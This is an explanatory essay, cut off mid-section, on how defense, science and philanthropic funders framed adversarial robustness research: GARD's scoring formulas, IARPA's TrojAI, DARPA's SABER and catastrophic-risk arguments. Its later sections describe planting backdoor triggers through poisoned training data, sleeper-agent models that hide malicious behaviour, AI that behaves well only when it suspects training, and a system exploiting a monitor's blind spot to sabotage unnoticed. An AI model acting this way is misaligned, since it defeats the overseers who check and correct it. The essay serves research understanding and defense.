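# How Defense, Science and Philanthropic Funders Framed Adversarial Robustness Research

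## Adversarial robustness and the three reasons for funding it

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine learning system keeps working when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. It grew into a large research field after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks. Three American funders with different missions have since paid for work on it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has presented it as protection against attackers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports civilian science, has presented it as computer security and as dependable engineering. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has presented it as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, the risk that advanced AI causes a global disaster or even human extinction. Some researchers have received money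 from more than one of these funders.

### The worst change within a limit

Much of the early work concerned classifiers, programs that take an input, such as a photograph, and give it one label from a fixed set, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit sign". Developers train a classifier rather than writing its rules by hand. They give it labeled examples and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit the labels well. A loss function gives each answer a number, higher for worse answers, and training is a search for parameters that keep the average loss low.

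An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen to make a model err. In the best-known kind, the alteration is too faint for a person to notice but still changes the label the model assigns. The term now also covers text that gets a chatbot to break its safety rules, but researchers developed the field's mathematics while working on image classifiers.

No model is robust against everything, so researchers specify a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any error or a particular one. In a "white-box" setting, the attacker knows the model completely; in a "black-box" setting, the attacker can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that even researchers with no interest in security need a threat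 model, because without one no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness.

As for what the attacker can change, the usual choice is a limit on size. Take an input *x* with correct label *y*, a way *D* of measuring the distance between two inputs, and a small number ε. The attacker may replace *x* with any *x′* that lies within distance ε of it. For images, a common rule is that no single pixel may change by more than ε. The damage the attacker can do to a model *f* is then the highest loss *L* within that limit:

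$$\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

Averaging this quantity over many inputs gives a standard measure of robustness (the lower the better). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method on the same idea. They looked for parameters θ that make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

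Here δ is the change to the input and *S* is the set of changes the threat model allows. In the inner step, a program attacks the model by repeatedly nudging each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, bringing the total change back within *S* whenever it falls outside. The outer step trains the model to label the resulting images correctly. Against the strongest attacks they tried, Mądry and colleagues' best network kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on a harder set of small color photographs.

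Those figures depend on how good the attacks were. Testers usually cannot compute the inner maximum exactly for a realistic network, so they search for it and may miss it. A few hundred random inputs are enough to estimate an average but not a worst case, and Carlini and colleagues note that other researchers quickly showed most published defenses to be weaker than their inventors had thought. The size limit is also artificial, since real attackers have no reason to respect it. Carlini and colleagues defend it as an exercise because a model that cannot resist tiny changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too, though one that resists them may still fail against larger changes.

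Models can also fail without an attacker when the conditions of use differ from the training data, a problem called distribution shift. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists lighting, weather and camera defects as causes, and includes work arguing that the adversarial robustness community had not studied such variation thoroughly. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds changes of style, such as a sketch of an object in place of a photograph. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues exclude failures that arise outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, from the scope of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

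Making a classifier more resistant to attacks need not make it more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. If most waterbirds in a training set appear against water, a classifier may come to rely on the background and then do badly on a waterbird photographed on land. Earlier work found that training against attacks can deepen this reliance on misleading cues. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports exceptions, based on an analysis checked on simulated data. When the misleading cue matched the label only moderately often, training on images with small per-pixel changes made the classifier depend on it less. Funding work on resistance to attackers may therefore either improve or worsen performance in conditions such as bad weather.

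### One misread road sign, described three ways

A self-driving car that misreads a road sign is probably the field's most familiar example, and it fits all three funders' purposes.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues described an attack designed to work on a real sign, seen by a moving camera from many distances and angles. They computed one pattern that fooled an image classifier across a set of photographs and simulated views, confined it to patches that looked like graffiti, and favored colors that a printer could reproduce. When they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a car driving toward it. The researchers had built the classifier themselves and had full knowledge of it.

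For someone worried about attackers, the useful measurement is how often a realistic attacker succeeds against the whole product, which can differ greatly from the success rate against a classifier. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published methods for hiding signs, including the sticker method, on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect, although in the other two the attack could work every time. One likely reason is that once the cars' systems had detected a sign, they kept it in memory until the car had passed, so an attacker has to hide the sign at every moment when the car might detect it.

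The attacker's incentives matter as well. Carlini and colleagues list road signs among their examples but note in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Such attacks are still technically possible, however. *CHAI* (2025) reports that signs with written commands can misdirect newer driving models that read text as well as images.

The same error can happen without an attacker. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had repeatedly failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs. In November the company issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over hand signals from police officers, according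 to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. By then, California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways.

An engineer who wants dependable cars will measure how often they fail in likely driving conditions, including conditions missing from the training data. Testing against a hypothetical attacker is still useful for this purpose. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs one time in a billion. If a determined adversary searches for a fault and finds none, that is much better evidence that none will occur by chance. This holds only if the changes the adversary is allowed to make include the conditions in question. Changes limited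 to ε per pixel do not include snow, or a ramp closure the software has never encountered.

After the first failures, Waymo could restrict its cars, file a recall and rewrite the software. People who worry about catastrophic risk have in mind systems so powerful that the first serious failure might leave no chance to make such corrections. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a low-stakes regime, where no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance, from a high-stakes regime, where developers must avoid the worst failures. On this view, the road sign matters mostly as practice, because it is a small, safe example of a capable model that nearly always works but fails badly on an input nobody tried.

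A researcher with this concern tolerates any number of harmless mistakes but asks whether any input, even one unlike ordinary data, could cause a disastrous one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that when catastrophic behavior is rare enough, testing may not be a practical way to find even one example, so the center wants methods for estimating its frequency instead. The paper also raises the possibility that an intelligent system might deliberately behave well whenever it suspects that it is in training. That problem, which road-sign classifiers do not pose, belongs to the study of misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers or users did not intend.

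Researchers can also measure whether robustness improves as models become more capable. The safety research group FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that robustness may keep lagging behind capabilities, since superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero had proved highly vulnerable to attack. If so, nobody can count on general progress in AI to remove the problem.

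The same failure rate can be acceptable under one of the three readings and unacceptable under the other two. Suppose a system for reading road signs misreads one in a billion, and a fleet of cars using it reads a million signs a day. By chance alone, the fleet will misread a sign about once in three years, which a safety engineer might well accept. But an attacker who discovers an input that causes the failure can print it and stick it on every stop sign in a city, so the low failure rate offers little protection. If the system instead controlled something whose failure could not be undone, one failure in three years would be far too many.

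Researchers knew that the reason for a study shapes its method. Carlini and colleagues observe that testing a spam filter against a real adversary will look very different from testing the worst-case robustness of a car's vision system. They give three common reasons for studying defenses, and preventing catastrophe is not among them. Only two, stopping attackers and testing worst-case reliability, match the funders' purposes. The third is a scientific reason, to measure progress toward human-level ability by how far machines close the gap with people on adversarial examples. That gap is enormous even where machines are otherwise more accurate.

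### How the money reaches researchers

DARPA organizes most of its research into fixed-term programs, each run by a program manager. The manager defines a problem, and the agency publishes a solicitation, a public call for proposals that sets the aims, scope and rules. Research teams bid for parts of the work, and the winners sign agreements with milestones and report their progress against them. The work is often divided into phases, and the agency can drop a team or change direction between them, so the manager can keep steering the research long after the money is awarded. GARD, the robustness program that DARPA announced in 2019, was one of these programs.

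NSF also publishes solicitations, but it influences research mostly before the award. Outside researchers review each proposal for its intellectual merit and its wider benefits to society, and an NSF program officer weighs their reviews and recommends which projects to fund. Applicants therefore have to persuade other scientists as well as the agency. Once funded, investigators file progress reports, but they can usually change direction in response to a result without asking permission.

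A philanthropic foundation can fund research without a public call for proposals. A staff member may approach a researcher, look into the work and recommend support within months. A grant normally covers a specific project and period, while a gift to a university usually comes with fewer conditions. Open Philanthropy has used both for robustness research, including a $100,000 gift to Stanford. It also once used a contractor agreement to reimburse four researchers for $2,351 of technology costs.

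If a funder's purpose influences researchers, the form of the funding should affect how strongly it does so. A DARPA team hears the funder's purpose at every review meeting, whereas the recipient of a gift may read it only once, on a web page.

### Motive, stated purpose and belief

Any claim that a funder "framed" this research is ambiguous about whose reasons are meant. A funder has private motives and may never publish some of them, such as a budget to defend, a wish to build ties with a promising laboratory or one employee's enthusiasm. It also has a purpose that it states in its calls, grant pages and announcements. The grantee has its own belief about what the work is for, which may match the stated purpose, be unrelated to it or contradict it.

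Outsiders can read a funder's stated purpose but have to infer any other reasons for a grant, and the people who recommended the grant may not have written its public description. According to a notice on Open Philanthropy's page about a three-year, $1.43 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the two staff members who investigated the grant reviewed the page but did not write it, and MIT staff also reviewed it before publication. The page is good evidence of what the funder was willing to say in public, but weaker evidence of what persuaded the people who recommended the grant.

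Grantees' writing needs to be read with similar care, because researchers write for reviewers and future funders as well as their colleagues. The MIT grant supported Aleksander Mądry's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". The 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues presents the same line of work as a route to security guarantees. Both descriptions fit the mathematics, but neither shows what Mądry himself thought the work was for. They also leave open whether a funder's stated purpose changes what the researchers it funds believe they are doing.

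## The defense case: protecting AI systems from deception

DARPA made its fullest case for robustness research in its February 2019 solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, which invited research teams to bid for work under the program of that name. The agency argued that machine learning was introducing poorly understood weaknesses into advanced systems, and that researchers who answered one attack at a time were not catching up.

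### Attackers ahead of defenders

DARPA described an arms race in which researchers would publish a defense and others would soon publish an attack that got past it. Attacks were also becoming easier to carry out because the newer ones required less knowledge of the target. By 2019, in DARPA's account, researchers had grown pessimistic and suspected that good defenses might be much harder to devise than new attacks. Some theoretical work suggested that attacks on commonly used neural networks were inevitable.

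The agency singled out one existing defense as promising, in which Mądry and colleagues had trained a model on the worst changes an attacker could make within a limit. The method was meant to work against any attack within that limit, including attacks not yet invented, so to that extent it offered a way out of the arms race. But training was slow, and the method did not protect against changes beyond the limit.

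DARPA concluded that the field lacked a theory of why models are vulnerable. It declined to fund defenses against single attacks and asked for defenses that would cover whole classes of threat. Hava Siegelmann, the program manager who launched GARD, compared the goal to an immune system, which identifies an attack, defeats it and remembers it for next time (DARPA press announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

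In a 2023 Open Source Initiative podcast, *How to secure AI systems*, Bruce Draper, who took over from Siegelmann shortly before the work began, gave a reason for a defense agency to pay to protect civilian technology. He described a city where a large share of the cars drive themselves. An adversary who could make those cars crash could tie up the city without attacking anything military. Carlini and colleagues had doubted that real adversaries have much financial motive to harm self-driving cars, but that doubt matters less if the adversary is a hostile state.

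Draper also thought that companies had little reason to solve the problem on their own. Most commercial AI was used for tasks where failure did little harm, such as recommending films, and he saw this as one reason Silicon Valley had not done more work on defenses. He wanted defenses in use before large attacks began, and he cited the internet as a warning. Engineers had connected the world's computers before thinking hard about malicious users, and security teams had been trying to catch up ever since.

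The argument depended on a forecast of large attacks, which had not yet happened. Draper knew of small ones, including an early case in which malware writers fooled a company's AI-based detector. Siegelmann described attack methods as "now in their infancy". The later tests on commercial cars suggest that attacks from the research literature often fail against complete products. This is a weaker objection for DARPA than for an insurance company, because the agency's mission is to prepare for technological surprises.

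The announcement also called the problem an "acute safety challenge". Its example was the altered stop sign, which could make a self-driving car accelerate through a junction. Siegelmann wanted machine learning to be "safe and incapable of being deceived". DARPA (2021) used the phrase "safety challenge" again when it released the program's first tools. The word "safety" therefore does not by itself distinguish DARPA's stated purpose from those of funders concerned with accidents or catastrophic risk. DARPA's purpose differs because the danger comes from someone who tampers with the system.

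### Theory, defenses and a testbed

GARD had three objectives: a sound theory of which AI systems can be defended and how, general defense algorithms based on that theory, and a framework for evaluating which defense works best in a given situation with the resources available. If some systems can't be defended, engineers could use the theory to identify them.

DARPA organized the bidding around these objectives and split it into two technical areas. Teams in the first could propose theory, defenses or both. A single team in the second would build a testbed, a software platform for running attacks against defenses and measuring the results. DARPA did not let any organization hold awards in both areas, so that none would evaluate its own defenses.

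The program was to last 48 months, in three phases:

- **Phase 1 (12 months):** defenses for a single sensor, such as one camera or one microphone.
- **Phase 2 (18 months):** defenses for several sensors at once, against combined attacks and attackers with more resources.
- **Phase 3 (18 months):** defenses for mixed inputs, such as sound with video, including defenses that adapt while the system is running.

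Reviews would take place about every six months, with the main evaluation near the end of each phase.

Every team building defenses had to work on still images and either audio or video. DARPA wanted image datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labeled photographs, because much earlier research had used datasets too simple to test defenses properly. The attacker's knowledge would also vary across scenarios, from white-box attacks to "blind" ones, in which the attacker knew little about the system and could not send it trial inputs. At least one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world. DARPA considered physical attacks especially important because a sticker on a street sign bypasses any defense that protects only data already inside the computer.

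The solicitation also imposed an unusual restriction by limiting GARD to published attacks, including any that appeared during the program's four years. Teams could not develop new attacks to advance their research. The testbed team would adapt published attacks to the program's scenarios. If the literature did not contain enough attacks for a project, the government would renegotiate the work.

DARPA gave no reason for this rule. It kept the program from adding new attacks to those already published, but it also weakened the tests. Researchers who break a published defense often do so by designing an attack for it, so a defense that withstood every published attack could still fail against an opponent who studied it closely.

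### What GARD left out

DARPA listed six kinds of work that it would not fund under GARD and gave a reason for each.

| Excluded work | DARPA's reason |
|---|---|
| Data theft, privacy attacks and "model inversion" (recovering private data from a model) | GARD is about attacks that make a model behave incorrectly by manipulating its inputs |
| Game theory, AI strategy, agent models and the general use of AI in adversarial settings | These are broad problems that fit other programs better |
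| Attacks on military or other government systems, and work on military datasets | GARD is basic research on machine learning under general adversarial assumptions |
| General robustness to noise | An attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never arise by chance |
| Ordinary cybersecurity for systems that happen to use machine learning | GARD is about weaknesses that the model itself introduces |
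| Methods that only detect attacks | Detection may help but does not fully solve the problem |

The exclusion of noise follows from the concern with attackers. Suppose an attack works only if 100 particular pixels each shift in the right direction, some brighter and some darker. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down with equal probability would produce that combination about once in 10³⁰ images. An engineer estimating failures from natural noise can ignore such an input, but an attacker who knows the model can compute it and use it every time. Testing a model on noisy images therefore shows little about how it will perform against an attacker.

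The solicitation did not sharply separate deception from ordinary reliability. Elsewhere in it, DARPA wrote that GARD should make systems robust to "the perturbations encountered in real-world operation", which sounds like ordinary reliability. Still, a team that wanted to study only sensor noise would have needed other funding.

DARPA also funded dependable engineering, but as a separate problem from deception, with a separate budget. Its Assured Autonomy program was developing ways to guarantee that learning systems, such as self-driving vehicles, behave safely in uncertain environments. The program's plans for fiscal 2020 included monitors to detect distribution shift. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), part of the agency's budget request, put the program's funding for that year at $25.55 million.

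More surprisingly for a Pentagon program, GARD's testbed scenarios were not to imitate any particular military system, and sensors specific to the Defense Department were not a focus. This made GARD easier for universities to join. DARPA reserved the right to restrict publication when research was likely to reveal how military systems perform, but it expected that fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish, could achieve GARD's goals. Contractors doing fundamental research were also exempt from the department's rules for protecting sensitive information. Foreign organizations could take part, subject to security and export laws.

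As a result, a professor could work on GARD for four years without handling any military data. The program's link to defense was its assumption that an adversary chooses the inputs, which academic researchers were already assuming before GARD began.

When asked in the podcast about dangerous uses of AI, Draper also distinguished the misuse of a system that works correctly from an adversary breaking one. GARD dealt with adversarial attacks, and he left misuse to ethicists, regulators and policy experts. Misalignment, in which a system pursues the wrong goal without any adversary, fits neither category well.

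### How DARPA scored a defense

The program's two main scores compare a model's accuracy under four conditions:

- *N*: no attack and no defense
- *P*: under attack, with no defense
- *B*: under attack, with an existing "baseline" defense
- *M*: under attack, with the new defense

DARPA suggested Mądry and colleagues' training method as an example of a baseline. The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the accuracy lost to the attack that the new defense recovers:

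$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}$$

A useless defense scores 0 and a perfect one, with *M* equal to *N*, scores 1. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the accuracy recovered by the new defense with the accuracy recovered by the baseline:

$$\text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

A score above 1 means that the new defense beats the baseline.

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate without an attack and 10% accurate under attack. The baseline defense raises accuracy under attack to 40%, and a new defense raises it to 60%. The attack lowers accuracy by 80 percentage points, of which the baseline recovers 30 and the new defense recovers 50. The new defense's DFOM is then 50/80, or 0.625, and its DIBD is 50/30, or about 1.67.

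DARPA set minimum targets for both scores in each phase.

| Phase | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The defense in the example passes both phase 1 image targets and fails both phase 2 targets. No defense could meet the phase 3 DIBD target of 3 in this example, because the baseline is already too good. Even a perfect defense, which restored accuracy under attack to 90%, would have a DIBD of only 80/30, or 2.67.

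DIBD is the new defense's DFOM divided by the baseline's. A perfect defense has a DFOM of 1, so DIBD can exceed 3 only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the accuracy lost to an attack. Mądry and colleagues' best network had kept 46% accuracy under attack on small color photographs. If an undefended network's accuracy on those photographs fell from 100% to 0% under attack, no defense could have a DIBD above 2.17 with theirs as the baseline. DARPA may have expected the baseline to do much worse on ImageNet-sized problems, where the target would make more sense.

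For sound and video the final target was 100, which is possible only if the baseline recovers less than 1% of the accuracy that the attack destroys. There was much less research on these inputs in 2019, so DARPA may have assumed that existing methods would barely work. But when the baseline is that weak, small differences in its accuracy have a large effect on the score. With the same *P* of 10% and *M* of 60%, raising the baseline from 10.5% to 11% cuts the DIBD from 100 to 50.

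DARPA warned that teams could game the simple difference between *N* and *M* by pairing a weak attack with a weak defense. If an attack lowers accuracy only from 90% to 88% and the defense does nothing, the difference is just two points, which makes the defense look effective. DFOM corrects for this by giving the same defense a score of zero. It cannot correct for a defense that stops a weak attack but would fail against a stronger one, so the choice of attacks mattered a great deal.

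The formulas also reflect the program's purpose, since both measure only the accuracy lost to an attack. If a classifier is wrong 30% of the time in ordinary use and an attack makes it no worse once the defense is in place, the defense gets a perfect DFOM. That 30% would matter a great deal to someone who wanted a dependable product. Neither score includes the defended model's accuracy when it is not under attack, although Draper said that robustness always reduces accuracy a little.

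Besides these two numbers, DARPA intended to judge teams on computing time, energy use, false alarms and how much an attacker needed to know. A defense might beat its target and still need too much computing power to be practical.

### What the program produced

GARD had about 15 partners by Draper's count, and universities did most of the research. Intel led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology and described the project as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort to improve cybersecurity. In the first phase, the team worked on object detection by checking how well the parts of a scene fit together in space, time and meaning. For example, an object that appears in one video frame and vanishes in the next might be a sign of tampering.

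GARD's most visible products are tools for testing. In December 2021 DARPA released a collection of them built by the technology company Two Six Technologies, IBM, the research organization MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. The central tool, the Armory testbed, runs defenses against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. Armory uses a library of attacks and defenses called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). ART began outside the program as a way for academics to share code, but GARD paid for improvements such as new datasets and evaluation methods.

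The collection also included APRICOT, a dataset for testing whether printed patches can fool systems that detect objects in real scenes. Google contributed "test dummies", defenses with known flaws that researchers could use to practice finding faults. DARPA said researchers often believed a defense would work against a range of attacks, but then found that a minor variation defeated it.

Draper defended publishing attack tools, even though it might seem to help attackers, by arguing that cryptographers had improved their systems by letting anyone try to break them. He also argued that countries share so much software that protecting only American systems would achieve little. He hoped developers would use ART to build stronger models and testers would use Armory to measure how vulnerable a model was before anyone relied on it.

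In March 2024, DARPA official Matt Turek said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the military and could adapt the tools to its own needs. Turek spoke of "state-of-the-art defenses" and gave the example of a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. Budget documents from the same period described GARD's purpose in more military terms than the solicitation had, warning that deception could let adversaries take control of autonomous systems. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing in fiscal 2025, because the program was ending.

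DARPA does not appear to have published the teams' scores against the DFOM and DIBD targets, so outsiders cannot tell how many defenses met them. Turek, who praised the work, is a senior official at the agency that paid for it. Draper was more modest a year earlier. He thought attackers would keep adapting, so he did not expect any single defense to last forever, and he hoped for a community that would spread new defenses quickly.

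Draper also said that practice was ahead of theory, although a sound theory had been GARD's first objective. Cryptographers can say roughly how much harder a longer key makes an attacker's job, but he said nobody could yet make an equivalent statement about adversarial attacks on AI. By his account, the program did better at giving people ways to measure the problem than at explaining it.

### Weaknesses planted in advance

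The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, announced TrojAI, a program on a related threat, in the same month as GARD. TrojAI addressed trojans, also called backdoors, which are hidden behaviors deliberately built into a model. The model works normally until it encounters a particular trigger. For example, an attacker might add a few images of stop signs with a small yellow square to the training data, each labeled "speed limit". The trained model would then read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread any with the square.

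An adversarial example exploits a weakness that the attacker finds, whereas a trojan exploits one that the attacker has planted. IARPA (2024) noted that a trojan's trigger could be something that exists naturally but is present only when the adversary wants to manipulate the AI, and gave the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. GARD also covered some attacks of this kind, since its teams could choose to work on poisoned training data.

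*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI program, explains why IARPA concentrated on inspecting finished models. Organizations often obtain models from outside suppliers or public collections and cannot see how they were trained, so an intelligence agency in that position needs a way to check the model itself. TrojAI began work on detection in 2020. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to more kinds of AI and to mitigation, which means neutralizing a trojan without ruining the model. Mitigation matters because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical.

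The program ran as a series of contests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and other evaluators prepared sets of clean and trojaned models, teams submitted programs to tell them apart, and a public leaderboard showed the results. The contests began with image classifiers and moved on to text, malware detection and large language models. Teams mainly used two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it, which is fast but less effective on larger models. Trigger inversion searches backward for an input pattern that would set off a trojan. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues considered it arguably the most successful method in the contests.

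The results were mixed. Methods that worked for images often needed substantial changes to work for text, and nobody found a way to confirm that a trojan was completely gone. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

The TrojAI teams' discovery of "natural" trojans, vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, weakens the boundary that DARPA had drawn around GARD. A classifier that identifies cows by the grass behind them has a natural trojan, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted one. Reese and colleagues write that this blurs the line between a flawed model and an attacked one, and that some of their methods can help find and fix AI safety flaws. Research funded to counter attackers had therefore uncovered a problem that also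 matters to engineers who aren't concerned with attacks.

Reese and colleagues also discuss "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to behave well until a trigger appeared and then act maliciously. The behavior survived standard safety training, and training against attacks sometimes taught the models to hide it better. Researchers concerned with misalignment worry that similar behavior could arise without a saboteur. Reese and colleagues treat it as a security problem and warn that current safety training may be insufficient "against determined adversaries".

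TrojAI was nearing completion in May 2025, according to *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* (2025), a notice from Peraton, one of the program's contractors. The final report, dated January 23, 2026, credits the program with helping to turn AI trojans from an academic curiosity into a recognized national security concern, though its authors admit they had hoped for more participation from outside researchers. It recommends that organizations using AI in critical systems set up a dedicated red team to test defenses by playing the attacker.

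### From the laboratory to the battlefield

In March 2025, DARPA launched SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a 24-month program to build a model red team for military AI. On the program page, *SABER*, DARPA wrote that researchers had been manipulating AI systems since at least 2014, but nearly always under well-controlled conditions, and that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in military operations. The risks to AI on the battlefield therefore remained "largely unknown".

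This claim is more cautious than the warning of coming "chaos" in GARD's announcement, and it fits the evidence from commercial cars better. It also gives DARPA a good reason to spend money whatever the test results. Commanders need to know whether laboratory attacks succeed in the field before they rely on the machines, and if most of the attacks fail, the military can concentrate on the few that work.

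SABER lifts several of GARD's restrictions. GARD's teams were not allowed to invent attacks, but DARPA asks for techniques and tools to generate "novel AI attack effects" in SABER's launch notice, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). GARD stayed away from military systems, while SABER's red team will attack ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. GARD also excluded ordinary cybersecurity, but SABER counts tampering with the computing environment in which a model runs as a valid attack, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

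Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, thinks earlier work focused too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links, he said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The plan for the program was four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles, a similar round with drones, and a final stage to record the lessons.

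SABER is narrower in one respect than the threat TrojAI describes. It excludes large language models and concentrates on systems that classify or detect things. Bastian said this was because industry was already testing language models, while few people were examining older kinds of machine learning inside battlefield equipment. DARPA has also kept the distinction on which it founded GARD. On its SABER page, it notes that much work has gone into natural distribution shift, then turns to what an adversary can do by controlling the input.

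The first known SABER contracts date from February 2026, almost a year after the program's launch. BAE Systems received one worth $3.9 million, according to the award notice, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin received one worth $4.7 million, according to the government contract tracker BidPulsar. HigherGov, another tracker, reports that the Lockheed Martin contract runs until the end of January 2028 and that DARPA received 51 bids. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million award in May. Universities did most of the work on GARD, whereas at least part of the SABER work has gone to large weapons manufacturers.

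## The philanthropic case: robustness as a way to make advanced AI safer

Open Philanthropy saw value in adversarial robustness research even where there was no attacker. It gave its fullest explanation when it granted $100,000 to Stanford for work on machine learning security by the cryptographer Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy wrote that such work probes how trained models perform in the worst case, which made it a promising way to ensure that models do the right thing in general. The funder also thought highly of Tramèr. It called the gift a "small nudge" and expected more money to move the field in a direction that suited its interest in risks from advanced AI.

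### From image classifiers to catastrophe

A funder worried about catastrophic risk has to connect mislabeled photographs with a disaster that has never happened. The argument needs four premises:

- Today's models fail badly on some inputs even when they do very well on average.
- More capable systems may inherit this weakness.
- Some of those systems will do work in which a single failure is too many.
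- Academic researchers can make useful progress now, with the models they have.

Few people dispute that image classifiers fail in the worst case, but many doubt that it matters. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini agreed that nobody is going to attack anything by making a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. He still thought the example pointed to something fundamental, because it is just as easy to make models perform terribly in settings that do matter.

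It is harder to show that more capable systems will have the same weakness. Models have improved at most things as developers have scaled them up, so this fault might fade too. In its guidance for grant applicants, Open Philanthropy (2025) itself predicted that failures caused by mistakes or misunderstanding would go away as models became more capable.

FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that vulnerable models are a safety concern even when no person attacks them. Most plans for keeping an advanced system under control use helper models, which score the main system's behavior during training or check it afterward. Training pushes the main system toward whatever earns a high score, so if a helper mistakenly gives some bad behavior a high score, training will tend to find that behavior and reinforce it. The main system then exploits the helper's mistake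 as an attacker would.

Suppose one plan in a million is bad but the helper rates it as excellent. A system that proposed plans at random would almost never propose one of these. But a system that searched a billion plans for the highest score would find about 1,000 of them and could easily choose one. The online debate over *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay about adversarial examples, included the same worry, that a judge that is nearly always right about natural inputs may be unsafe for guiding a huge search through unnatural ones. One participant doubted that training against attacks would help, because it seemed to treat the symptoms and not the cause.

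The helper argument explains why the weakness would be dangerous in a more capable system, but it does not show that the weakness will persist. Helpers will also improve. Whether they will improve faster than the systems they judge is an empirical question that experiments on image classifiers cannot settle.

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), a public call for technical AI safety research, Open Philanthropy explained why it thought one failure could be too many. It argued that human-level AI could do AI research, speeding up progress until AI systems far exceeded human ability. Survival would then depend on avoiding unwanted behavior, so the systems would have to be extremely reliable. The funder conceded that this kind of misalignment was speculative and that its reasons for expecting it were "plausible (but not conclusive)".

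A second model can monitor the first, so safety need not depend on one model never failing. Even a weak monitor can offer good protection if each harmful action has an independent chance of being caught. If the monitor catches only one harmful action in five and sabotage takes ten such actions, the sabotage goes unnoticed with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But the chances are not independent if the first model has found an input that the monitor always misreads. It can use that input for all ten actions, which makes the monitor useless. Open Philanthropy similarly argued against relying too heavily on monitors, because people or the AI itself might learn to exploit the monitors' defects.

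The case for starting right away was that academics could not experiment on superhuman AI, but they could study image classifiers and measure one of their failures exactly. However, philanthropists usually look for neglected problems that money can help solve. FAR.AI admitted that researchers had already given robustness a great deal of attention and had made only modest progress, so a few more papers might have made little difference.

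Open Philanthropy could answer, as it did with the Stanford gift, that it wanted to steer the field and not just enlarge it. That is a better argument, but it changes what counts as success. A good paper on image classifiers would not be enough, because the researchers or their students would also have to apply what they learned to the failures that worried the funder.

### Olsson's distinction

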